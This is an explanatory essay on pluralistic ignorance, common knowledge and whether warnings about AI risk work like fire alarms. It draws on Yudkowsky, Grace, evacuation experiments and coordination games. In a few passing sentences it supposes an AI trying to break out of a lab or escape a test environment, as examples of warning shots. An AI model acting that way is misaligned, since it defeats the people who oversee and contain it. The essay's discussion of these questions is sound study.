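# Do alarms work by creating common knowledge? Pluralistic ignorance and warnings about AI

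## What the claim says and the terms it uses

There are two views of why people leave a building when a fire alarm rings. On the evidence view, they leave because the alarm makes them think a fire is more likely. On the permission view, the alarm lets people who were already uneasy leave without looking foolish, because everyone has heard it and knows that everyone else has heard it.

A fire alarm works whichever view is right, so the difference matters little for fires. It matters more for dangers that develop slowly and that experts dispute. If the evidence view is right, better evidence should bring more action, but if the permission view is right, evidence can accumulate for years while privately worried people wait for one another to act.

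Eliezer Yudkowsky brought the permission view into debates about artificial intelligence with his essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, and MIRI announced the essay in its *October 2017 Newsletter*. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means an AI system able to do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. The phrase "fire alarm" was still in use in 2026, when Zvi Mowshowitz gave his newsletter *AI #179 Part 2* the subtitle "Hearing The Fire Alarm". That issue covered bills in the US Congress about AI systems that escape control.

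### The argument

Put as a list, Yudkowsky's reasoning runs like this:

1. Smoke seeping under a door is better evidence of a fire than a ringing alarm is.
2. People nevertheless respond readily to alarms and hesitantly to smoke.
3. So what holds them back from reacting to smoke is mainly the fear of looking foolish, and not doubt about the fire.
4. The alarm removes that fear by making it common knowledge that leaving is acceptable.
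5. Signs that AGI is near will always be arguable, as smoke is.
6. So nothing will do for AGI what the alarm does for fire, and people who wait for such a sign before they start work will start too late.

Everyday experience shows that fire alarms are weak evidence of fire. Yudkowsky could not recall ever leaving a building because of an alarm and finding that there was a fire. To show that people are slow to react to smoke, the essay cites a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students completed a questionnaire while the room slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but five of eight groups of three did nothing, and students sitting with two actors who feigned indifference responded only 10% of the time.

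Yudkowsky concluded that embarrassment makes people hesitate when they see smoke, even though they tell themselves there probably isn't a fire. If doubt about the fire were the real reason, he argued, they should hesitate even more at a fire alarm, which is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is. This argument assumes that smoke and alarms don't differ in other ways that matter, such as the years of fire drills that teach people to respond to alarms. Katja Grace, a researcher who studies AI forecasting, later disputed it at length.

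The signs of AGI are bound to be arguable, partly because even the people closest to an invention tend not to see it coming. In 1901, by Yudkowsky's account, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw one. Milestones do not settle the matter either, because when a machine does something impressive, people learn about the task as well as the machine. After the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, a reasonable person could conclude mostly that chess was easier than it had looked. Yudkowsky took the later success of the Go program AlphaGo more seriously, but granted that anyone could publicly argue the same about Go.

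Yudkowsky thought the standards that leading researchers had set for themselves were no more help, because they would be met too late. These researchers would believe AGI was near when they could see how to build it with their current tools, when their own work stopped feeling difficult, or when an AI struck them as smart in ways that still felt magical.

The explainer *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* distinguishes a fire alarm from a "warning shot". An AI trying to break out of a lab would be a warning shot. A fire alarm would be a milestone that people widely agreed to treat as a sign of AGI coming soon. People had proposed chess, Go and the Turing test as fire alarms, but AI has since passed all three without wide agreement that AGI was imminent. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect warning shots to be unclear too, as they explain in *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their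 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky's social diagnosis has changed little. He told the journalist Reed Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, that "humans have a long history of not wanting to sound alarmist."

In a 2017 essay, Yudkowsky predicted that nothing short of a running AGI would be an unmistakable sign that everyone agrees on and that lets people act without feeling nervous about being too early. This prediction is compatible with worry about AI becoming respectable. Yudkowsky allowed that close to the end people might find it acceptable to say AGI was ten or fifteen years off, and that more famous scientists might speak up.

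Two of the essay's points also don't depend on the permission view, so someone could accept them and still reject everything the essay says about embarrassment and alarms. Yudkowsky argued, borrowing from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that people would start preparing now if aliens were due to land in thirty years. He also argued that institutions that handle a problem badly before a shock usually handle it badly afterwards.

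### Beliefs about other people's beliefs

A first-order belief is what a person thinks about the matter itself, such as how dangerous AI is. A second-order belief is what that person thinks other people believe about it. Pluralistic ignorance is one kind of mismatch between the two, in which most members of a group privately hold a view but wrongly think most others do not.

*A century of pluralistic ignorance* (Miller, 2023) traces the idea to the psychologist Floyd Allport, whose student Daniel Katz surveyed white members of American college fraternities. Most had no personal objection to admitting racial minorities, but they believed that most other members did, and they kept voting to exclude. "Ignorance" is a slightly misleading word for this, since the students were confident in their mistaken belief about where the group stood.

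Some researchers, including Miller, use "pluralistic ignorance" for any systematic misjudgment of one's peers. *Social Sampling and Expressed Attitudes* uses the term more strictly, only for cases where people in the majority believe they are in the minority. The permission view needs something close to the strict version. Suppose 80% of AI researchers were worried, but researchers guessed that only 60% were. They would be underestimating how many of their colleagues were worried, but a worried researcher would still expect most of them to agree and would have little reason to hide their concern.

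Pluralistic ignorance can coexist with the false consensus effect, which is people's tendency to assume that others are like themselves. Suppose 60% of a group is worried, but the worried members guess 40% and the calm ones guess 20%. The worried members guess higher than the calm ones, which is the false consensus effect, but both guesses are too low. *The Illusion of Disapproval*, a study of attitudes toward tattooed teachers, explains that detecting pluralistic ignorance requires asking people both what they think and what they believe the relevant group thinks, then comparing the answers. Silence alone isn't enough evidence, because people who say nothing may not be worried.

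Groups seem to get into this state in two quite different ways. In a large, scattered group, people see only a sample of their peers, often the loudest or most extreme ones. In a small group, people can all see each other, but everyone is pretending to be calm. Latané and Darley wrote that no member of a crowd wants to be "the one to cry 'Wolf!'" Each bystander knows that their own calm is an act but assumes everyone else's is real. Miller doubts that a single theory can cover both cases. This is a problem for the analogy with AI, because the smoke-filled room held a small face-to-face group, while the people whose views on AI matter are mostly a large, scattered group, even if they sometimes meet in small rooms.

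### Five colleagues

Suppose five colleagues at an AI company each privately worry that the system they are building is dangerous, but none of them has said so. Each sees that the other four look calm and concludes that they are happy with the work. This shared mistake about one another's views is called pluralistic ignorance.

Someone then runs an anonymous poll and emails everyone the result, which is that all five are worried. Each person reads the email alone. This ends the pluralistic ignorance and gives the five mutual knowledge, meaning that everyone knows a fact but may not know that the others know it. Two of the five are Ana and Ben. Ana knows that Ben is worried, but she does not know whether he opened the email. For all she knows, he still thinks he is the only one who is worried and would stay silent if she raised the subject. Ben has the same doubt about Ana, and all five could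 go on saying nothing for months.

The next morning their manager reads the result aloud in a meeting. It is now common knowledge that all five are worried, which means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) has a similar case, in which each student in a class privately knows that the instructor will be late, and then one of them says so openly. If Ana's colleagues have all read their email, they learn from the meeting only what the others know, and nothing new about AI or how many of them are worried.

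The evidence view and the permission view predict different things about the step from the email to the meeting. When Ana reads in the email that four well-informed colleagues are worried, she has some reason to become more worried herself, since they may have noticed something she missed. If she speaks up at that point, either view can explain it. Her evidence about the danger stays the same between the email and the meeting, so if she speaks up only after the meeting, the permission view looks better, unless she was moved by the manager's willingness to read the message out.

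Game theorists' formal models of coordination rely on an endless chain of "everyone knows that everyone knows", and a long-standing objection is that no human mind could hold such a chain. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, found that people use a shortcut. They seem to infer the whole chain from an openly shared event. Participants read about two people who witnessed an event, such as a car crash, in each other's presence. On average, participants were 88% certain that the two knew about the event, and still 73% certain of beliefs about beliefs nested six levels deep. The event has to be public, not just obvious. If neighbors each watch an act of vandalism through a gap in the curtains, they all see it plainly, but none of them knows that the others saw it.

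When a fire alarm rings, it becomes common knowledge that the alarm has rung, and people already share an understanding that they leave when it does. The alarm can hardly make it common knowledge that there is a fire, since it often rings when there isn't one. Yudkowsky does not distinguish the two in his essay. He credits the alarm with creating common knowledge of a fire and, a few lines later, calls it poor evidence of one.

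This leaves a gap in the argument about AGI. That every sign will be arguable does not rule out an alarm, because a fire alarm is also arguable evidence and works anyway. AI lacks a prior agreement about what to do when some particular thing happens. Yudkowsky would presumably reply that nobody will reach such an agreement, and the record with chess and Go gives that reply some support. Still, people can agree on a response in advance even when they disagree about how to read the evidence.

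### What a warning can change

A warning about AI, such as a report, an open letter or an accident, can change people's estimate of the danger, their beliefs about what others believe, and the social penalty for acting. On the evidence view, a warning works mainly by changing the estimate of the danger. On the permission view, it works mainly by lowering the social penalty, which it does by correcting people's beliefs about what others believe.

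That last link can fail. Miller describes white American parents in the 1950s who privately thought it fine for their children to play with Black children. Telling them that most white parents agreed might not have changed what they did if they still expected even a few neighbors to disapprove. A rebuke is just as unpleasant when you know that most people agree with you, and at work it may come from your boss. Speaking up can also become less risky while beliefs about others stay the same, for example when a company promises not to punish employees who raise concerns and they believe it.

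Most real warnings do all of this at once. An open letter from well-known scientists is evidence because the signers know the subject. It is also a public count of worried people, and it makes it safer for others to say the same thing. So a burst of activity after such a letter does little to settle which view is right.

Yudkowsky proposed a way to separate the effects by introspection. He asks readers to imagine that they think AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within some number of years, and that this feels too uncertain to act on. They then imagine that everyone else on Earth also puts it at 50%, and that everyone thinks some policy is the right response to those odds. If acting feels very different in the second case, their hesitation was not really about the odds. The test holds the estimate of the danger fixed, but it changes more than how embarrassing it would be to act. A policy that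 everybody supports is also far more likely to work, so a person who cares nothing for appearances might reasonably decline to push for it alone and join in once others do.

### What has to be true about AI

Suppose the permission view is right about fires. It carries over to AI only if two further things are true:

1. Many people are privately worried about AI.
2. They wrongly think that others are not.

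If few people are privately worried, there is no hidden concern for a public signal to reveal, and publishing everyone's real opinion would make it common knowledge that most people are calm. If many people are worried and already know this about each other, something else must explain their silence, such as their salaries or not having anything obvious to do. *Bystander Apathy*, an earlier post by Yudkowsky, gives two main reasons why groups fail to act in emergencies. One of them is diffusion of responsibility, where everyone hopes that someone else will step up first. The 2017 essay explains the inaction by pluralistic ignorance alone.

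After the email, the five colleagues no longer misjudge each other, but they lack common knowledge, and a public announcement could still get them talking. So a weaker version of the claim might hold even if worried people judge their peers correctly.

Surveys can test both premises, and there have been several attempts. The essay offers little evidence for them. Its best story is about a conference panel at which most of the famous researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, while two stayed quiet. Those two might well have been hiding their disagreement. Yudkowsky then asked the panel to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two people gave tentative answers, and Yudkowsky concluded that the panel's confidence was not based on a model of future progress. He may be right, but lacking a model is different from being secretly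 worried. Elsewhere, the essay describes researchers who put AGI decades away because they cannot see how to build it with the tools they have. If they honestly think that, they are not hiding anything, and making it socially safe to act would not lead them to act.

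## The case that alarms work as evidence, authority or habit

In a reply to Yudkowsky, Grace (2021) accepts most of his account of the psychology. She tentatively agrees that people avoid visible caution because they expect others to judge them for being afraid, a hypothesis she calls "fear shame", and that groups make this worse. But she doubts that a fire alarm works mainly by making it common knowledge that leaving is acceptable. She also doubts that people need such a moment of common knowledge, because they usually escape dangers, including fires, without one.

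### When a companion ignores the alarm

If an alarm makes it socially safe to leave, a calm companion should not affect whether someone leaves once it rings. Grace points to a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which a smoke alarm also goes off. The person sitting alone jumps up to investigate, while people sitting with actors stay put. The researchers never wrote this up, so it is little more than an anecdote.

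Kinateder and Warren (2016), in *Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments*, ran a controlled experiment on the same question. They told 150 participants that the study was about visual attention and gave them pairs of images to match. Ten minutes in, a fire alarm above the door went off, with a siren and flashing lights. Some participants were alone. Others stood next to an accomplice of the experimenters, who either glanced at the alarm and went on matching images or looked at it and walked out. Half the participants were in a real room and half in a virtual copy of it.

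The regression that Kinateder and Warren report implies these numbers of people leaving, out of 25 in each cell:

| | Alone | Companion stays | Companion leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real room | 17 | 3 | 23 |
| Virtual room | 9 | 6 | 15 |

Yudkowsky wrote that a fire alarm promises us "with certainty" that we won't be embarrassed if we leave. That is hard to reconcile with the real room, where both people could hear the siren and one person's indifference was enough to keep 22 out of 25 people from leaving.

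The results also fit the evidence view poorly. If the calm companion had convinced people that there was no fire, they should have rated the danger lower, but their ratings did not differ reliably between the three conditions (p = 0.08) and did not help to predict who left. Participants gave only one rating, afterwards, and a larger study might well find a difference. As it stands, the experiment counts against Yudkowsky's account of alarms but lends some support to his view that the presence of others holds people back for reasons other than the odds of a fire.

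### What else an alarm might do

The simplest alternative is that alarms tell people about a fire they hadn't noticed because they were asleep or on another floor. Grace guesses that alarms mostly help in this way. When she looked for stories about fire alarms saving lives, she found people who had been asleep or elsewhere in the building, but nobody who had been sitting politely in the smoke until the alarm went off. She admits that the second kind of story is less fun to tell, and that the fire statistics she remembered seemed to show that most people who die in fires are awake. Yudkowsky's comparison of alarms with smoke doesn't apply to people who are asleep, because they haven't noticed any smoke. For them, even an alarm that is usually false means that a fire is much more likely than on an ordinary night.

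Alarms also give people evidence they can point to. When Grace smells smoke and gets up to look for a fire, her friends often think she is being foolish, because her only evidence is what she smells. If an alarm rings, she can do the same thing and seem reasonable. She compares this to buying from IBM, a choice that is easy to defend if it goes wrong. In this explanation, people still fear looking foolish, but the alarm can help without creating common knowledge. One person can use such evidence to persuade one skeptical friend, and slightly better evidence helps slightly more. Her examples of such evidence for AI in 2021 included the language model GPT-3 and a survey she had helped run, in which the median machine learning expert gave about a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

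Authority may matter more than either. Grace has mostly seen people obey alarms in schools and dormitories, where anyone who stays inside can expect a row with the campus police or the fire brigade, so leaving shows only that they want to avoid the row. Some evacuation research is consistent with this. *Pedestrian behavior during evacuation from road tunnel in smoke condition* describes an experiment in which a bus stopped inside a tunnel and was surrounded by artificial smoke. The passengers knew they had joined an evacuation study but did not expect smoke. They talked about it but stayed in their seats, even after a siren sounded and they all became alarmed. The first nine people left only after a voice announcement told them to go to the nearest emergency exit. *Evacuation behaviors and emergency communications* describes an unannounced drill at an underground station. Evacuation took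 up to 9 minutes with an alarm alone, and between 1 and 7 minutes when the station added voice announcements, staff directions or visual displays.

An announcement also removes doubt about what the siren means, so a defender of the evidence view could claim both results. The authority account also leaves open how authorities manage to be cautious without embarrassment. Grace answers that they write the rules at a distance from the emergency. A dean who decides in March that everyone must leave when the alarm rings does not look frightened when it rings in October. Grace imagines a university that occasionally panics about AI and makes all its researchers go outside and work on the problem for a while. An institution could do this, but she sees no reason why its alarms would be any better at tracking real danger than a dormitory fire alarm, which burned toast can set off.

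People may also leave when an alarm rings out of habit. A reader commenting on *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* observed that smoke is public too, and that the difference is years of drills since childhood. An individual can also choose a trigger alone, by saying "I'm not worried about this smoke, but I'll go if the alarm rings" at a time when saying so isn't embarrassing. The same reader suggested choosing a fairly arbitrary advance in AI and training people to respond to it, but then questioned the point of doing so, since people should already be evacuating.

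A siren's noise is also so unpleasant that even a person with no fear of fire has a reason to go outside, so a frightened person can leave without appearing afraid. Grace thinks almost any unrelated reason to leave would have the same effect, such as a frail mother who insists on going at the first whiff of smoke, or free beer in the parking lot.

Grace guesses that real alarms do a mixture of all these things, perhaps while also creating some common knowledge. Parts of this mixture support Yudkowsky's view more than they seem to. An order, a horrible noise and a piece of citable evidence can all help a worried person leave without admitting to worry, so embarrassment is still part of the problem. But if these accounts are right, people can deliberately reduce the embarrassment a little at a time.

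### What everyone is supposed to know

The permission view needs an answer to the question of what exactly becomes common knowledge when an alarm rings. Grace goes through the candidates:

- That there is a fire. This can't be right if alarms are usually false.
- That the alarm is ringing. This is plausible, because nobody can miss a siren, whereas one person may notice a wisp of smoke before the others do. But everyone still has to decide how seriously to take the siren, and can look timid in deciding.
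- That there is a small chance of fire, such as 1%. This could work in principle. If you privately think the chance is 5% but fear your friends will assume you are fleeing a 0.01% risk, you may be less willing to leave than if you all agreed on 1%. In practice hardly anyone knows what probability an alarm implies.
- That leaving is not embarrassing. This only restates the effect, without saying how leaving stopped being embarrassing.
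- That the risk is high enough to leave. Grace likes this one best, since it spares people the judgment for which others might mock them. It doesn't explain how everybody came to agree, and she wouldn't expect her own housemates to follow her outside.

She adds a more general problem. Suppose you know that people sometimes ignore alarms and look down on anyone who responds. When an alarm rings, you can't be sure this isn't one of those times. Nobody else can be sure either, and everyone knows that. Common knowledge requires certainty at every level, so a few well-known failures should be enough to stop any alarm from creating it.

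This objection works against the strict definition of common knowledge, but it shows less about behavior. To leave a building, people need only be confident enough, not certain, that others will see leaving as normal. Game theorists have defined graded forms of common knowledge for such cases. This confidence can also vary by place, so an alarm might create it in a school, where everyone has drilled together, but not in a shared house where cooking regularly sets the alarm off. Grace's observation that people mostly obey alarms in large institutions fits this explanation as well as it fits authority.

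### Is smoke better evidence than an alarm?

A simple inequality shows what Yudkowsky's inference from smoke and alarms to embarrassment requires. Suppose a person leaves when

pL > c + s

where p is the probability of a fire, L is the harm they would avoid by leaving if there is one, c is the practical cost of leaving and s is the embarrassment. Yudkowsky reasons that p is lower for an alarm than for smoke, and yet people leave, so s must have fallen. This works only if p really is lower, c is unchanged and people do leave more readily for alarms. All of these are open to doubt.

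The students in the 1968 experiment saw white vapor coming out of a vent, which is weaker evidence of fire than smoke from a known fire. According to the original paper, which Grace quotes, many of those who stayed thought it was steam or air-conditioning vapor, several thought it was smog, and two suggested a "truth gas" meant to make them answer the questionnaire honestly. They were right that it wasn't a fire. Grace recalls seeing figures suggesting that alarms that automatically call the fire department indicate a real fire at least 15% of the time. It isn't obvious that an odd vapor in a university building indicates one more often.

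A siren also makes it hard to work, so people give up less by leaving than they would if the room were hazy but quiet.

It isn't clear that people respond more readily to alarms than to smoke. In the real room, 68% of Kinateder and Warren's lone participants walked out when the alarm sounded, compared with the 75% of lone students who reported the smoke in 1968. With passive companions, the figures were 12% and 10%. The similarity may be partly luck, since walking out is not the same as reporting smoke and the experiments were almost fifty years apart. But the results don't suggest that an alarm makes people less influenced by a calm companion. One reader commenting on *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* reported normally ignoring alarms and feeling more hesitant about them than about smoke, as Yudkowsky said a person guided by the odds of a fire would.

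So the argument from smoke to embarrassment is weak. Embarrassment might still be what keeps people in their seats, but that needs other evidence.

### Other people's calm

If each student in a group of three had behaved as they would alone, the chance of at least one reporting the smoke would have been 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%, but somebody reported it in only three of the eight groups. The evidence view can explain this too, because each student could see two others who had noticed the vapor and weren't bothered. That is a decent reason to think it harmless, and copying others can be rational. Grace questions whether the groups made a mistake at all, since they were never in danger and people who are alone may be the ones who overreact.

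The students' later accounts support this reading to some extent. They said they had rejected the idea of a fire, and didn't describe being afraid and hiding it. They also claimed to have paid little attention to the others, which can't be the whole truth given how differently the lone students behaved. Grace doesn't think their testimony counts for much against fear shame, because a person who badly wanted to avoid seeming scared might well convince themselves that the smoke was steam. That is fair, but it makes the theory hard to test by asking people, since it would fit whether they admitted hiding their fear or denied it.

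Researchers who study evacuations haven't settled whether passive companions lower people's sense of danger or lead them to ignore their own judgment. *Risk perception in fire evacuation behavior revisited*, a review of the field, says both are possible and calls for more studies. The risk ratings from the alarm experiment weakly support the second explanation.

Even if people do ignore their own judgment, fear of looking fearful may not be the reason. Grace lists situations that feel similar to her but don't involve looking scared, such as wearing a cape in public, or getting up from a questionnaire because hundred-dollar bills seem to be falling outside the window. She borrows the word "groupstruck" for anyone hampered by being watched. One explanation she suggests is that walking out of a group amounts to asking the others to follow, which is painful if nobody does. Saying "I'm just going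 outside because I'm unreasonably cautious" should make leaving harder if the problem is looking fearful, but easier if the problem is seeming to give orders. Her intuition is that it would make leaving easier.

### Concern that builds gradually

Grace describes how people usually behave when they smell something odd and no alarm has sounded. Someone casually asks whether anyone else can smell it. Another person sniffs and says yes, maybe it's smoke. A third gets up to look. Each remark makes a slightly more worried one acceptable, and the group gradually becomes more alarmed or goes back to what it was doing. Eventually somebody may risk embarrassment and leave, which makes leaving easier for the next person. Grace thinks shame slows this process but doesn't stop it.

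Her examples from history include the ozone layer and recombinant DNA, the splicing together of genetic material from different organisms. The nearest thing to an alarm about ozone was a 1976 report in which the US National Academy of Sciences found strong evidence that certain industrial gases were depleting the layer. Several countries then banned uses of those gases. But a smaller group had already been worried enough to investigate, so she likens the case to one person smelling smoke, going to look, and coming back to tell the others. With recombinant DNA, a few scientists became worried about some experiments, and their growing concern led to the Asilomar conference on the risks, though other scientists opposed them until the end.

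She sketches both cases briefly, and they don't rule out a role for public signals. A report from a national academy is highly impersonal and public evidence, and a conference lets worried people see that others are worried too. But the cases do show that people can act on a disputed danger before there is an unmistakable sign of it. Yudkowsky can accept that some people will do so, but his claim needs the stronger point that too few will act and that they will act too late.

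Grace partly agrees about AI. She says in a note that she is more worried than average and suspects that the moment when people act together will come too late. But she objects to concluding that people should act now because no alarm will ever sound. If most people thought the world was flat, the lack of an alarm telling them it was round would not be a good reason to decide that it was. She thinks people should judge by the evidence they have, and correct for the likelihood that being around others has made them too relaxed.

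A commenter on her essay replied that she had proved the wrong thing. The commenter argued that Yudkowsky would happily agree that alarms rarely occur in nature, since creating common knowledge takes resources that someone has to provide. For the commenter, the question was what happens without alarms, and there was remarkably little evidence of people coordinating well ahead of a danger when no such mechanism existed. The commenter offered COVID-19, the Challenger disaster, Chernobyl and global warming as counterexamples.

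This is a good challenge, and the ozone layer and recombinant DNA cases answer only part of it, because each involved a public body or meeting before the main action. The list of disasters is weaker, because each disaster had several causes and the commenter does not show that anybody's worry stayed hidden because there was no public signal. A list of failures also leaves out the dangers that people dealt with quietly.

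The two sides are closer on what to do. Grace stresses that people build fire alarms, and suggests that anyone who thinks the lack of one for AI matters should try to build one. That would mean choosing measurable benchmarks early and getting respected institutions to agree beforehand on what precautions each benchmark calls for. She also thinks Stephen Hawking's warnings about AI were more like a fire alarm than AlphaGo was, because a famous person had taken responsibility for the judgment.

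Grace (2026) raises a different difficulty in her later *An easy coordination problem?*, where she questions the common belief that coordinating to limit dangerous AI is infeasible. She points out that four of the people who appear to be giving in to the arms race say themselves that AI poses a huge and imminent risk, so embarrassment about admitting worry does not explain why those four keep racing.

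### Three tests

Separating the views requires changing one thing at a time. The table gives what each view predicts when it is the whole story.

| Change | Evidence view | Permission view | Authority or habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announce to everyone together a warning that each has already received privately | No change | More people act | No change, unless the announcement is an order or people have drilled for it |
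| Keep the warning equally public but make it more reliable | More people act | Little change | Little change |
| Let people act without anyone seeing | No change | More people act | Habits persist, but orders may lose force |

The announcement test is easy to spoil because people can learn something about the danger from who makes the announcement, as with the five colleagues and their manager.

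Buildings with a history of false alarms provide a rough version of the reliability test. *The effects of three environmental factors on building evacuation time* lists fatigue from frequent drills and false alarms among the reasons people ignore alarms. The siren is still just as loud and public, so the evidence view explains this most directly. Fatigue from drills is also hard to explain on the habit view, since practice should strengthen a habit. But residents who have sat through repeated false alarms have also learned that their neighbors stay put, so the permission view could also explain why they ignore the siren.

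Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, had students overhear what sounded like an epileptic seizure. Some thought that they alone could hear it, and others thought that one or four unseen people could hear it too. The students who believed others were listening were slower to report the seizure, although the other listeners could not see what they did. Fear of being watched explains the delay poorly, and so does other people's calm, which the students could not observe. Darley and Latané concluded that people felt less responsible when others could help. That explanation may not apply to fires, where one person's leaving doesn't get anyone else out.

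A more recent study points the other way. For their student thesis at Lund University, *The effects of a researcher's presence during VR experiments*, Siljehav Ozimek and Nilsson (2026) sounded a virtual fire alarm while 54 people answered questions in virtual reality. More of them reacted when the researcher had left the room. Embarrassment would explain that, but so would relying on the researcher to deal with any emergency. The reactions recorded also fell well short of evacuating a building.

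Even with privacy, someone who thinks it useless to act alone may still wait for a public signal.

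## Game theory of public signals

Waiting for others before acting can be rational, as a small game shows. Ana and Ben, two of the five worried colleagues, must each decide whether to raise their concern at work. If both speak, each gets a payoff of 2. If only one speaks, that person loses 3 and the silent one gets 0. If neither speaks, both get 0.

Let q be the probability that Ana gives to Ben speaking. Her expected payoff from speaking is

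2q − 3(1 − q) = 5q − 3

so speaking is worthwhile only if q is above 0.6. Suppose q starts at 0.4. Speaking would lose her 1 on average, and she says nothing. Then the manager reads out the poll, q rises to 0.9, and speaking gains her 1.5 on average. Ana thinks the AI system is exactly as dangerous as she did before. Only her prediction about Ben has changed.

New evidence could also get her to speak. If test results made the system look more dangerous, speaking would presumably be worth more to her whether or not Ben joined in. Raising both of her payoffs from speaking by a little over 1 would be enough to make her speak, even with q still at 0.4. So the game shows that the permission view is coherent, but it gives no reason to prefer it to the evidence view.

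The game assumes that actions are strategic complements, meaning that each person gains more from acting when others act. If Ana speaks, she gains 2 if Ben joins in and loses 3 if he doesn't, a difference of 5. Most of the theory that follows also assumes this, and its conclusions can reverse where the assumption is false.

The game also has two equilibria, outcomes where neither person would gain by changing course alone. Either both speak or both stay silent. Both people prefer the first, but the silence can last indefinitely because neither would gain by being the only one to speak.

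### Two accounts of common knowledge

If Ben is in the same position as Ana, he will speak only if he expects her to. To predict him, she has to consider what he thinks she will do, which depends on what he thinks she expects him to do, and so on. Common knowledge is the usual solution to this regress.

The philosopher David Lewis explained in 1969 how people with finite minds could have it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his account, it needs a public event, such as the manager reading the poll aloud, that meets three conditions:

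1. Everyone has reason to believe that the event happened.
2. The event gives everyone reason to believe that everyone else has reason to believe it happened.
3. The event gives everyone reason to believe the fact in question, which here is that all five are worried.

People must also share background information and standards of reasoning, and know that they do. The chain of "everyone knows that everyone knows" then follows. Lewis meant that people would be entitled to draw each conclusion in the chain, so nobody has to think through every step.

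A warning about AI could easily fail the third condition. Even if it were common knowledge that a model had tried to escape from a test environment, people might draw different conclusions from the incident, so its meaning would not be common knowledge.

The economist Robert Aumann gave a more mechanical account in 1976. It lists the ways the world might be and, for each person, groups together the ones that person can't tell apart. You can move from the actual one to any possibility that somebody can't distinguish from it, then repeat the step from there. A fact is common knowledge if it holds in every possibility you can reach this way.

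This explains why the private email didn't create common knowledge. Ana and Ben had both read it, but Ana couldn't rule out that Ben hadn't opened it, and if he hadn't, he couldn't have ruled out that Ana was calm. So a world in which Ana was calm was two steps away, even though Ana knew she wasn't. The meeting removes the first step, because nobody in the room can think that the others missed the announcement.

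An announcement can matter even if everyone already knows what it says. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, two people at a picnic have barbecue sauce on their faces, and each can see the other's face but not their own. The cook announces that at least one person is messy, which everyone already knows because everyone can see a messy face. He says he will ring a bell repeatedly until everyone who is messy has wiped their face. Nobody moves at the first ring. Each messy diner then reasons that if their own face were clean, the other would have seen no messy faces and wiped their own at the first ring. Both therefore wipe their faces at the second ring.

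The example makes the two views of alarms harder to separate. The cook's announcement gave nobody direct news about the sauce, but it let the diners learn whether it was on their own faces by watching what others did. A public warning might likewise first change only second-order beliefs and then change people's estimates of the danger.

Aumann proved that if two people start from the same prior probabilities, and their current estimates of something are common knowledge between them, the estimates must be equal. This is because each person's estimate is evidence about what that person has seen. So if AI researchers started from the same priors, making their estimates of the risk common knowledge should bring the estimates together as well as make it easier to speak. If they keep disagreeing in public, the theorem implies that they have different priors or lack common knowledge of how the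 others reason.

### The electronic mail game

In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein showed that even many private messages might not do the same job as one public announcement. In *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, Morris and Shin (1996) explain the result with two generals who must attack together, and the same reasoning applies to Ana and Ben.

Suppose there is a 90% chance that the system has a serious flaw, and only Ana sees the test result that shows whether it does. The payoffs are as before if there is a flaw, but anyone who speaks when there isn't one loses 3. When there is a flaw, Ana's computer automatically emails Ben's. His computer confirms receipt, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one does.

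1. If Ben gets no message, he is about 92% sure that there is no flaw, so he stays silent.
2. Suppose Ana's computer has sent the first message and received no confirmation. Either her message got lost or Ben's reply did, and the first is slightly more likely, at 50.25%. If her message got lost, Ben will be silent. So q is below 0.5, short of the 0.6 she needs, and she stays silent.
3. Suppose Ben got the message but has heard nothing since his confirmation. There is a 50.25% chance that the confirmation got lost, which would leave Ana in the position just described. So he stays silent too.

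The same argument applies however many messages arrive. After seventeen confirmations, Ana and Ben both know that there is a flaw, and each knows that the other knows, and so on for many levels, yet neither speaks, just as if the first message had been lost. Rubinstein himself found this hard to reconcile with how we would expect people to behave.

Turning off the confirmations makes speaking together an equilibrium, although they can still both stay silent. Ana's computer sends a single message, and she is 99% sure that Ben has it. If he plans to speak when he gets it, she should speak too, and if she plans to speak, he should speak when he gets it. The confirmations prevented this because Ana expected one, and when none came, she thought Ben had probably not received the message.

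Small differences in timing can cause the same problem. In another version that Morris and Shin describe, the message always arrives, either instantly or after a short delay, but the two people have no synchronized clocks. Each wants to wait until the other has probably started, so the only equilibrium is for neither to start. *Faulty Communication* extends Rubinstein's result to groups of more than two people who meet publicly but never all together. A company that discusses a danger team by team would be in roughly this position.

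There are good reasons not to take the email game too literally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Binmore and Samuelson showed that long exchanges don't occur if messages cost something to send, and the philosopher Harvey Lederman traced the paradox to the assumption that the players' rationality is common knowledge. If Ana thinks Ben is likely enough to just go ahead after a few messages, she should go ahead too. Laboratory experiments can test whether people do this.

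The paradox also depends on a conflict of interest, because Ana would rather let Ben speak alone than speak alone herself. Suppose she would also lose 3 by leaving him exposed, perhaps from guilt. She should then speak whenever q is above 0.375, so her original 0.4 is enough. Morris and Shin show that when such a threshold is below one half, no system of messages can undermine coordination so badly. With a 10% chance of no flaw, there is an equilibrium in which both speak at least 75% of the time. Loyalty among colleagues can therefore partly substitute for a public signal.

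### Making common knowledge a matter of degree

Monderer and Samet had already given the standard answer to Grace's objection that common knowledge requires certainty at every level in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (1989). A fact is common p-belief if each person thinks it at least p likely to be true, each also thinks it at least p likely that everyone thinks so, and so on without end.

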